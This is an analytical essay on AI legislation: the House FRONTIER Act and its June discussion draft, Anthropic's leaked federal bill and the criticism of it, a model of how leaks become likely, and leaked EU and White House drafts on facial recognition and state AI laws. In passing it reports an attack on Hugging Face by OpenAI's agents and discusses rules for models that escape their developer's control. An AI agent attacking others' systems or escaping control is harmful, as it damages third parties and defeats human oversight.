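The best evidence for the other side would be the drafting files of the sponsors in New York and Illinois. Wiener says his colleagues worked with New York legislators, but not who learned what from whom. Text copied from SB 1047 would show that the failed bill had been useful, while text from Anthropic would favour Amodei. Amodei could supply part of this evidence by publishing the alternative designs he wrote in 2024 and the stronger draft Anthropic prepared before SB 53.

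## Two federal draft bills of 2026, one published and one confidential

On 4 June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of a federal AI law and asked for criticism. Seven weeks later they introduced a revised part of it as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also wrote a federal bill that year, but gave it only to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the text and published it on 16 October.

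Both drafts dealt with catastrophes that a frontier model might cause, and both would have stopped states from making some of their own rules on the subject. The similarity of the texts makes it possible to compare what their sponsors learned from readers.

### A draft with readers waiting

Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called their 269-page draft the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them in releasing it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte wanted to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" before formally introducing a bill.

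Wiener asked for criticism of his California outline in 2023 and heard almost nothing. The House draft drew a lot, probably because it had complete legal wording and sponsors from both parties. People in Washington had been talking about it for weeks before it appeared, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. A few days before publication, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began advertising in Massachusetts, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

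The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to publish a safety framework explaining how they decided whether a model posed a catastrophic risk. The sponsors defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that broke the rules could have paid up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed private organisations to audit developers, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The draft would also have protected whistleblowers, raised the penalties for fraud committed with AI and made companies disclose more about layoffs linked to AI.

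Most of the argument was about preemption. The bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still have regulated how people used one. Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call noted that the bill itself drew no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

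Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. The industry was more favorable, and TechNet, an association of technology executives, later described the draft as a "constructive starting point".

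### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with the same four colleagues. It covers only one part of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and the sponsors substantially rewrote that part.

| | Discussion draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier AI, jobs, education, fraud, cybersecurity | Frontier AI only |
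| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI over three years |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Federal overseer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Not mentioned |
| State laws overridden | Those on developing AI models | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
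| How long states stay overridden | Three years | No end date |

Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the bill itself, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), describe duties that increase with the size of the developer:

1. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations publishes a report on each new model and tells the government about serious incidents.
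2. A large developer also publishes a safety framework, follows it, pays for an independent audit every year and joins a public register.
3. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also hires a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.
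4. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
5. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model without going to court. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding.

The developer may demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and may then appeal to a federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. An order can cover a model that the developer is still building or using only internally, but the British amendment that ControlAI advised on would not have allowed ministers to shut down an unreleased model.

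Drafters also have to settle details such as when the new 72-hour deadline starts. It runs from the moment a developer learns enough to "establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, so a developer who discovers an old incident isn't already late.

### How much the comments changed

Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill and said "that process worked", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. ARI's response is better evidence than a sponsor's praise, because ARI had paid for advertisements against the plan. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson was pleased that the sponsors had dealt with some of the critical concerns public interest groups had raised.

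Comparing the two versions shows what changed, but the reasons are harder to establish. The shorter reporting deadline may be partly a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which became public the week the FRONTIER Act appeared. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* says the faster deadline was probably a good call in the circumstances. The sponsors may have dropped the whistleblower protections because they meant to put them in a different bill.

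The preemption clause, which had drawn the most criticism, now covers fewer laws and protects state rules on children, government purchasing and the people who deploy AI. But its three-year limit is gone. ARI objected that the sponsors were permanently restricting the states, and that wording meant for catastrophic risk might also preempt patient and consumer safety laws.

ARI also found that states would lose their powers at once, while the federal system of verifiers would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support much of this. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer need not hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one gets a licence. If officials and companies used all the time allowed, the first verifier would start work about eighteen months after the law passed, even if one got a licence the day the rules came out.

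Carson also complained that, unless the government stepped in, developers would still weigh the benefits and risks themselves when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, predicted that the new Under Secretary would have fewer resources than the center in the June draft, and pointed out that this official could raise the thresholds for coverage but never lower them. The ban on lowering them looks like a mistake, because the bill tells the Under Secretary to take account of improvements in algorithms, which let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power. An official could therefore conclude that 10^26 operations had become too high a threshold and have no power to change it. Smaller errors remain too, such as later clauses that refer to the bill's numbered definitions by letter.

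Despite these faults, the act won over several groups that want strict rules. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now, quoted by Capitol Releases, said it wasn't perfect but was the strongest federal bill on frontier AI so far. Rep. Trahan's office reported a similar view from the consumer group Public Knowledge in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked that it left technical standards to licensed verifiers instead of fixing them in law. The sponsors had answered some of the objections to their June draft, and critics were now arguing about details of the July draft.

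### Anthropic turns its framework into a bill

Six days after the House draft appeared, Anthropic published its own proposals, the Advanced AI Framework. The company wanted Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay a dangerous release. Quartz (2026) lists the four dangers the framework covered: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up the development of more AI. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each offence.

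Anthropic said Congress should not block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*.

Anthropic then wrote the framework up as a bill and gave it to "a small number of congressional offices", according to Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team. The text was still circulating in September, according to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Politico published it on a Friday, and by the following Monday lawyers and campaigners had gone through its main clauses. The two best summaries of the text and of the lawyers' and campaigners' criticism are *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

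### The critics' case, clause by clause

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Critics thought the numbers were too high. That objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same numbers and also requires an imminent risk before the Secretary can issue an order. Anthropic's draft was narrower than the company's public framework, though, because it omitted AI that speeds up AI development from the grounds for blocking a model.

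Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model and prove the danger separately from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the model would be stopped before the developer could argue its case.

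Evaluators of AI models would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research organisation LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft let developers pay their evaluators, and the House sponsors let them pay their compliance auditors, in both cases only if the payment did not depend on the result. The main difference is the licence, which a verifier can lose under the FRONTIER Act if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. This threat matters more because the act shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

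The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not state laws on child safety and civil rights. Hashim found this close to the FRONTIER Act, except that the draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court might find it harder to restrict a frontier model under Anthropic's bill than under existing law.

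The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Since states could not do so either, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, another critic, argued that a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. This objection is hard to answer because Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year.

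Hashim also credited the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act, with good provisions on security at AI companies and ways of dealing with models that escape containment and with automated AI research. But Hashim argued that the FRONTIER Act dated from July and that the public wanted stronger rules after a summer of incidents, so a weaker bill in the autumn could waste the opportunity.

Several critics attributed the weaknesses to Anthropic protecting itself. The government had already forced Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline once, in a way Mowshowitz calls terrible and improvised, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz accepted that officials might abuse the power but thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

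### What Anthropic replied

Cimino answered within days in a post. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post at length and disputes it almost line by line. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its newer ideas, such as deliberately slowing AI development, were not ready to become law.

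Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it, and that the text could become a starting point for negotiations. Cimino's defence would work better if the draft had only added duties, since Congress could add the missing ones later, but the draft also took powers away from the states. If Congress had passed it as written, the state rules would have ended at once, and the rest of Anthropic's programme would have come later or never.

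Cimino conceded the most on preemption, admitting that the wording was "not precise enough". He promised new language to clarify the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also gave a political reason for including preemption, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit state regulation.

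He defended the court orders, comparing them with the emergency powers governments use against dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He said the bar for an order should be meaningful, but not so high that nobody ever used the power. Mowshowitz thought the comparison failed because a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while losing control of an AI system might be impossible to undo. Even in workplace cases, officials can get a temporary court order without warning the employer. Mowshowitz added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

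Cimino said that Anthropic had copied the threshold of 50 deaths from California law. It was "probably time to re-evaluate" it, he added.

### Amodei's admissions

In December Amodei went further, in the same X post that recounts his part in California's two bills. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language account, he agreed with Cimino that several congressional offices had asked for the text, though neither man named them. Amodei had told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that the company was serious about its proposals and not just posing in public. He also thought that, for the first time, a federal AI law might do more than override the states.

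He described the text as one of many pieces that many lawmakers would combine over a long process, and not even a first draft of a complete law. But he accepted responsibility for two mistakes. He said Anthropic should not have made the language look finished, because people who saw it after a leak were bound to take it for a whole bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad.

Amodei had not read the text himself. He said the draft wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047, spent weeks in Washington talking to lawmakers and probably presented the bill publicly. This makes the error easier to understand, but the offices that received the draft had no obvious way of knowing how little attention he had given it, and a staff member could reasonably have treated it as Anthropic's considered position.

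He still prefers courts to an agency with unlimited discretion. In his view, having to convince a judge makes an agency more rigorous, while an agency that can block any model it likes never has to develop a disciplined procedure and may end up approving things too easily. He gives no example. His argument also addresses unlimited power, which the FRONTIER Act does not grant. The Secretary must give written reasons, defend them at a hearing and then face a court. In practice, the disagreement is about whether the model keeps running during this process.

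Amodei also insists that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public. The leak lets outsiders check this claim. The draft broadly follows the framework on independent testing and incident reports but, by Amodei's own account, departs from it on preemption, because the company said in June that it would accept preemption only in exchange for a rigorous federal law.

### Where the bills stand

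Amodei now says Anthropic will support internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI's self-improvement, and a power to delay unsafe models. He writes that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. On that point he has moved close to what Carson demanded in June. Cimino had promised a new preemption clause, but Amodei isn't sure the company will write bill text again. He thinks an informal framework that lawmakers can borrow from might work better.

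The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and had moved no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes before January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third text in the Senate, and have handled it differently from the other two. They have not published it, but Senate staff were getting comments on it from both AI companies and public advocacy groups, according to Semafor, so at least some of the likely critics had seen it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report based on aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. According to that report,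 the bill would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block some models, with a right of appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state laws.

Anthropic's preference for courts has caused disagreement in the Senate too. The three senators were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with the company held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which relays Punchbowl's reporting. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop models. So the court clause in the leaked draft was probably deliberate, unlike the breadth of the preemption clause.

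### The arithmetic of leaks

How likely is a confidential draft to stay confidential? Suppose that each recipient leaks it with probability p, and that what one recipient does has no effect on the others. Each keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all n recipients keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | 5 recipients | 10 recipients | 40 recipients |
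|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 55% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 87% |

The values of p are illustrative, but they show how quickly the risk of a leak grows even when every recipient is trustworthy. If p is 2 per cent, a leak becomes more likely than not with the 35th recipient.

Real recipients don't act independently, and they also forward drafts. If ten people each pass the draft to three colleagues, forty people have it, and at 2 per cent per person the risk of a leak rises from 18 to 55 per cent without the sender knowing.

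Some recipients are also more likely to leak than others. An office working on a rival bill has more reason to embarrass the sender. If one of ten recipients has a 30 per cent chance of leaking and the other nine have 2 per cent each, the chance of at least one leak is about 42 per cent. People in a group of five may keep quiet because the sender could easily work out who talked, while a group of forty gives a leaker more cover. Each recipient's chance of leaking, p, then rises with the number of recipients, n.

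The most important failure is that all the recipients read the same text, so they are all more likely to leak it if it is explosive than if it is dull. Suppose nine drafts in ten are dull, with a 0.5 per cent chance that any given recipient leaks, and the tenth is explosive, with a 15.5 per cent chance. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak among 40 recipients, across all drafts, is about 26 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if every draft carried the same 2 per cent risk. The chance is lower because leaks are concentrated in the few explosive drafts.

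The average badly understates the risk for an explosive draft, which leaks 81 per cent of the time with ten recipients and is almost certain to leak with 40. Anthropic's text contained a preemption clause, the most bitterly disputed provision in American AI policy, and circulated shortly before an election in which AI was an issue. The company should have planned on the text becoming public.

The leak is weak evidence of how careless the recipients were. Anthropic hasn't published how many offices received the draft, and even ten very discreet readers, each with a 2 per cent chance of leaking, would let a draft out nearly one time in five.

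### What secrecy gained and who missed the draft

Anthropic gained at least several weeks in which its draft circulated without public criticism, and it could give legal wording to the offices that had asked for it without having to defend every clause. Those offices may also have sent useful comments, but neither Cimino nor Amodei mentioned any, and the revisions they promised came only after outsiders had complained.

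A lawyer who studies AI legislation, the general counsel of a campaign group and a policy specialist on audits found the faults within a few days. Anthropic could have asked such people for comments in confidence. If its list had ten names and each reader had a 2 per cent chance of leaking, adding three more would have raised the overall risk from 18 to 23 per cent. Critics may be less discreet than congressional staff, and if each of the three had a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the risk would have been about 40 per cent, a considerable increase. But any leaked text would probably have been better, and Anthropic could have shown that it had listened to people who disagreed with it.

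State officials had even more at stake, because the draft would have overridden laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic says it played a key part in getting the Illinois law passed. Legislators who wrote those laws could read and debate the House sponsors' clause on state powers in June, but they could comment on Anthropic's only after Politico published it.

Anthropic's draft also leaked without an explanation. Obernolte and Trahan released theirs with a statement that it would change, and Trahan's office published answers to common questions about it. Anthropic had to explain after the leak that its text was incomplete, and by then the company was "on the defensive", according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). A first-page note listing what was missing would have leaked with the draft, so readers would have seen that it was incomplete.

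Secrecy explains only part of the difference in how people received the two bills. Readers are quicker to suspect a company that writes its own rules than they are to suspect lawmakers. The FRONTIER Act was also the stronger bill, and expectations had risen between June and October. If Anthropic had published the same text in October, Calvin would no doubt have been just as angry about the court clause. The House sponsors also worked on their draft in private at first, but they published it while they could still change it.

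## Leaked government drafts in Brussels and Washington

Politico's readers could be fairly sure that Anthropic had not meant them to see its bill. Leaked government drafts are harder to interpret because officials sometimes give them to reporters on purpose. In January 2020, reporters obtained a European Commission paper that raised the idea of a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places. In November 2025, reporters obtained a draft order by President Trump against state AI laws. Both drafts worked as trial balloons, whether or not anyone intended them to. The Commission dropped the idea within weeks, while Trump signed a revised order 22 days after the date on the draft.

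### A ban the drafters advised against

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was writing a white paper on AI to set out policy options before proposing a law. By 16 January 2020, Politico had reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was considering banning face surveillance for up to five years, according to *EU Leaders to Consider Ban on Face Surveillance* (2020) by EPIC, an American privacy group. The news site Euractiv then obtained the draft. Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* quoted the key clause, which would bar companies and public bodies from using facial recognition in public spaces "for a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)". The EU would use that time to work out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks.

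The ban was part of one of five options. The others were a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, binding rules for high-risk uses, changes to safety and liability law, and a system of national supervisors. The drafters thought the Commission would most likely combine the last three.

The drafters also argued against the ban, warning that it might hamper the technology's development. They wrote that it would be "preferable to focus at this stage on full implementation" of existing data protection law (quoted in Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*). Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy in Freiburg, noted that the drafters had also suggested exceptions for research and security. Most people who heard about the leaked draft heard only that the EU might ban facial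 recognition.

### The retreat

On Monday 20 January, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, were both in Brussels and disagreed about facial recognition. Pichai wanted governments to deal with it soon and suggested "a waiting period" before anyone decided how to use it. Smith compared a ban to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do. He said charities used the technology to find missing children, and that the only way to improve a technology was to use it. The Japan Times (2020) added that Google had said the previous month that its cloud business was not selling general-purpose facial recognition while it worked out safeguards. A pause would therefore have affected Google less than a company already selling the technology.

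More than 100 campaign organisations had asked data protection officials for a moratorium on facial recognition the previous autumn. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, used Pichai's remarks to demand that the United States stop police use of the technology. Some governments had plans at stake, including Germany, which wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

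The next version of the white paper, dated 21 January, did not mention a moratorium, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The dates make it doubtful that Smith's criticism led the Commission to drop the idea, because the leaked text was a December version and staff had had weeks to change it before anyone outside complained. Speaking anonymously to the *Financial Times*, one person familiar with the December draft said the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed a ban, and another said that the "security community" opposed it. The Irish Times carried the report as *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*.

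The public learned of the retreat at the end of January from a Reuters report in The Star, *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020), which noted that the Commission was still collecting feedback. A February draft left each member state to decide when to allow the technology. Stephanie Hare, a researcher on biometric technology, said the Commission seemed to have "got cold feet".

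The European Commission published the final text, its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on 19 February without a ban. It instead classed all remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features) as high-risk. The Commission promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify using such identification in public. The words "if any" left room for a later prohibition. The public had until 19 May to comment.

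### A different ban in the AI Act

In January 2021 the European Parliament proposed a moratorium on facial recognition in public and semi-public spaces, according to EPIC's *European Parliament Guidelines Call for Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2021). That April a draft of the AI Act leaked a week before the Commission was due to adopt it. Tech Monitor reported that the leaked text would have banned AI for indiscriminate surveillance. Members of the Parliament wrote that "a ban is needed" on biometric surveillance. A Commission spokesperson told CNBC that any text seen before adoption was "by definition not 'legitimate'" (Verdict, 2021).

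The Commission's official proposal, published on 21 April 2021, prohibited one kind of facial recognition, the live identification of people in public places by the police. A presentation on the website of the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate laws, described the list of prohibitions as "deliberately narrow". The negotiators later lengthened it. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says European data protection bodies and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now played an important part in protecting fundamental rights during the negotiations.

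| | Leaked paper, January 2020 | AI Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not use it | Public bodies and companies | Police and others enforcing the law |
| What they may not do | Use facial recognition in public places | Identify people live, by face or other biometric data, in public places |
| For how long | Three to five years | No end date |
| Exceptions | Possibly research and security | Searching for certain victims and missing people; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

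The AI Act's prohibition applies to different people than the 2020 ban, though it looks like a smaller version of it. With a broad enough exception for security, the 2020 ban could have stopped a supermarket from scanning its customers' faces while letting the police keep using the technology. The AI Act restricts the police and leaves the supermarket to data protection law. Its exception for missing people closely resembles the example Smith gave in Brussels.

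The AI Act's prohibition also covers only live use. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024) contrasts this with identifying people afterwards from recordings, which the Act regulates but does not generally ban. Member states can choose whether to use the exceptions, much as the February 2020 draft would have let them decide. Italy had switched on real-time facial recognition by October 2026, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026).

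### Six pages against the states

On 18 November 2025 Trump complained on social media that state regulation threatened investment in AI, and called for a single federal standard. According to FedScoop, he wanted it in the defence bill that Congress passes every year, or in a separate bill. Republican lawmakers were already trying to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the defence bill, although the Senate had rejected a similar measure by 99 votes to 1 in July.

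The next day reporters had a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Officials had marked it "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft", a label for unapproved internal papers (Macias, 2025, *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows*).

The drafters proposed that the Justice Department set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and that the Commerce Department list the state laws that conflicted with federal policy. States with listed laws would lose some of their federal broadband funding, and other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission would look for ways to override state rules on AI disclosures and outputs. White House staff would write a proposal for Congress.

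Civil society groups responded that evening. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, called the plan a free pass for the administration's "tech billionaire buddies". Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that a president "cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop". Hendrix (2025) quoted both in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*.

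Criticism from Trump's own party probably mattered more to the White House. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and the conservative activist Mike Davis spoke out against overriding state laws, according to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws*. They called it a bailout for big technology companies. Some Republicans in Congress wanted to protect their states' broadband money. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the wording under negotiation for the defence bill should leave states "some role".

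On 21 November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had put the order on hold. Three days later the law firm Crowell & Moring still told clients, in *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025), that Trump was preparing to sign it. In early December the attempt to use the defence bill failed. Trump signed a revised order on 11 December.

### What changed before the signature

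The final text is the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14365.

| Clause | Draft, 19 November | Signed order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Attacks California's frontier AI law as "purely speculative" and blames a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | Drops both attacks; still criticises Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination |
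| Congress | Asks staff to write a proposal for a federal law | Also says the administration "must act with the Congress", and presents the order as a stopgap until a national standard exists |
| Lawsuits | Against state AI laws generally | Against state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
| Commerce Department's list | Laws that conflict with federal policy | "Onerous" laws that conflict with it; may also name laws that promote innovation |
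| Broadband money | States on the list lose funds not meant for building networks | The same, but only for states whose listed laws are "onerous" |
| Other grants | Agencies take "immediate steps" to review them | Agencies review them after consulting the president's AI adviser |
| FCC and FTC | Look for ways to override state rules | Almost unchanged |
| Proposal for Congress | No limits on which state laws it would override | Must spare lawful state rules on child safety, most data centre matters and the state's own use of AI |

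The limits on the proposal for Congress are the clearest concession to the governors and to Thune, because they leave some subjects to the states. The clauses on lawsuits and funding have no such exceptions, so a governor with a strict child safety law received a promise about a future bill but no guarantee against being sued in the meantime.

The new sentence about Congress answers part of Hall's objection, since it concedes that a national standard needs a law, but the legal position hardly changed. *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, had already pointed out that the draft itself did not cancel any state law and relied instead on lawsuits, agency rules and funding conditions. Under the signed order, a state loses broadband money only if the Commerce Department finds its law "onerous". Because the order does not define that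 word, the change does little for a state that wants to keep both its law and its money.

Supporters of AI safety laws gained the least. The final order dropped the criticism of California's SB 53, but SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and disclosure laws remained a target. The Commerce Department still had to list state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to report information, and the FCC still had to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. Rules on catastrophic risk are not among the subjects the president's staff had to exempt, and no governor named in the Axios report had defended such rules.

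The White House may have listened to the objections, but the sequence of events does not prove that it did. Lawyers might have narrowed the clause on lawsuits without any leak, since drafts usually change before a president signs them. The defeat in the defence bill may also explain the friendlier wording about Congress, because Trump now needed lawmakers to try again.

### The order since then

The database Digital Policy Alert lists the order as in force since the day Trump signed it. The order set deadlines of 10 January 2026 for the Justice Department's task force and 11 March for the Commerce Department's list. Despite the threat, the argument continued in the states, and companies were still lobbying hard against new AI bills in California in 2026.

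Only Congress could override state laws outright, and members of both parties took this up in federal bills in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would protect state rules on children and government purchasing, two of the subjects that the order also directed Trump's staff to spare. If the November reaction led to these exceptions, they may be its most lasting result.

### Plants, leaks and the cases in between

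In *The Leaky Leviathan*, the American legal scholar David Pozen (2013) explains why it is so hard to tell whether the government meant the public to see a document. He distinguishes a leak, which the president has not approved, from a plant, which the president or close aides arrange anonymously. A plant lets the White House test a policy, warn a foreign government or respond to news without taking official responsibility for the statement. A White House official told Pozen that for every major national security announcement "there is a structured layout of how we will do the leaking".

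Planting an anonymous story works only if readers can't be sure who is behind it. If the government caught and punished everyone who leaked without permission, readers would soon assume that any remaining anonymous story came from the White House and stop believing its denials. Pozen concludes that presidents have an interest in tolerating unauthorized leaks, because they make planted stories harder to identify. He counts only about a dozen prosecutions of media leakers in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917. In a mid-1980s survey, 42 per cent of current and former senior officials said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press.

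Many disclosures fall between leaks and plants, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". For example, a cabinet secretary's aide may talk to a reporter with the secretary's tacit approval but without asking the White House. Pozen judges how far a disclosure was authorised by how close the source is to the president, how well the disclosure fits the president's wishes, and how likely the president would have been to approve of that person releasing it in that way. A story can also begin with a leak and then gain White House help, if the reporter calls and officials there decide to help in order to influence the article.

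In a published reply, the political theorist Rahul Sagar (2013) disagrees about the motive. He argues that the executive tolerates leaks because legal, technological and political obstacles prevent it from stopping them. If Sagar is right, a larger share of anonymous stories are genuine leaks, and readers have less reason to suspect that a story was planned.

Both scholars write mainly about classified secrets, whose disclosure can be a crime. "Predecisional" is not a secrecy classification, so whoever passed on the November draft probably risked losing their job at most. That makes the source even harder to infer, because readers can't learn anything from the absence of a prosecution.

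### Why the November draft is hard to read

Axios wrote that the White House was "floating" the order, and Hendrix wrote that the administration had circulated it and was gauging reaction. Trump had demanded a federal standard the day before, so publicity for a plan to get one suited him. Several news organisations had the draft almost at once, as one would expect if somebody had handed out copies.

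An official who opposed the plan could also have sent it to several reporters, hoping that the governors would stop it. The marking on the document doesn't settle whether it was planted or leaked, because an official who planted it would have good reason to leave the label on to make a later denial believable. The White House called talk of orders it had not announced "speculation", a response that would work equally well in either case.

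Such clues are weak evidence of whether a draft was planted or leaked. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the White House would give the same answer nine times out of ten in either case, hearing that answer leaves the odds even. If wide early coverage is twice as likely after a plant, seeing it raises the chance of a plant from 50 to 67 per cent. Leading journalists told Pozen that they often did not know how much permission their own sources had to talk.

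It isn't clear who in Brussels could have authorised the leak, because the Commission has many departments under a group of commissioners. Those departments had reportedly never seriously discussed the ban. A supporter of the ban inside the Commission might have leaked the draft to win public backing, or an opponent might have leaked it so that Smith and the interior ministries would attack the ban early. The draft dated from December and already argued against the ban, which weakens the theory that von der Leyen was testing a plan she favoured.

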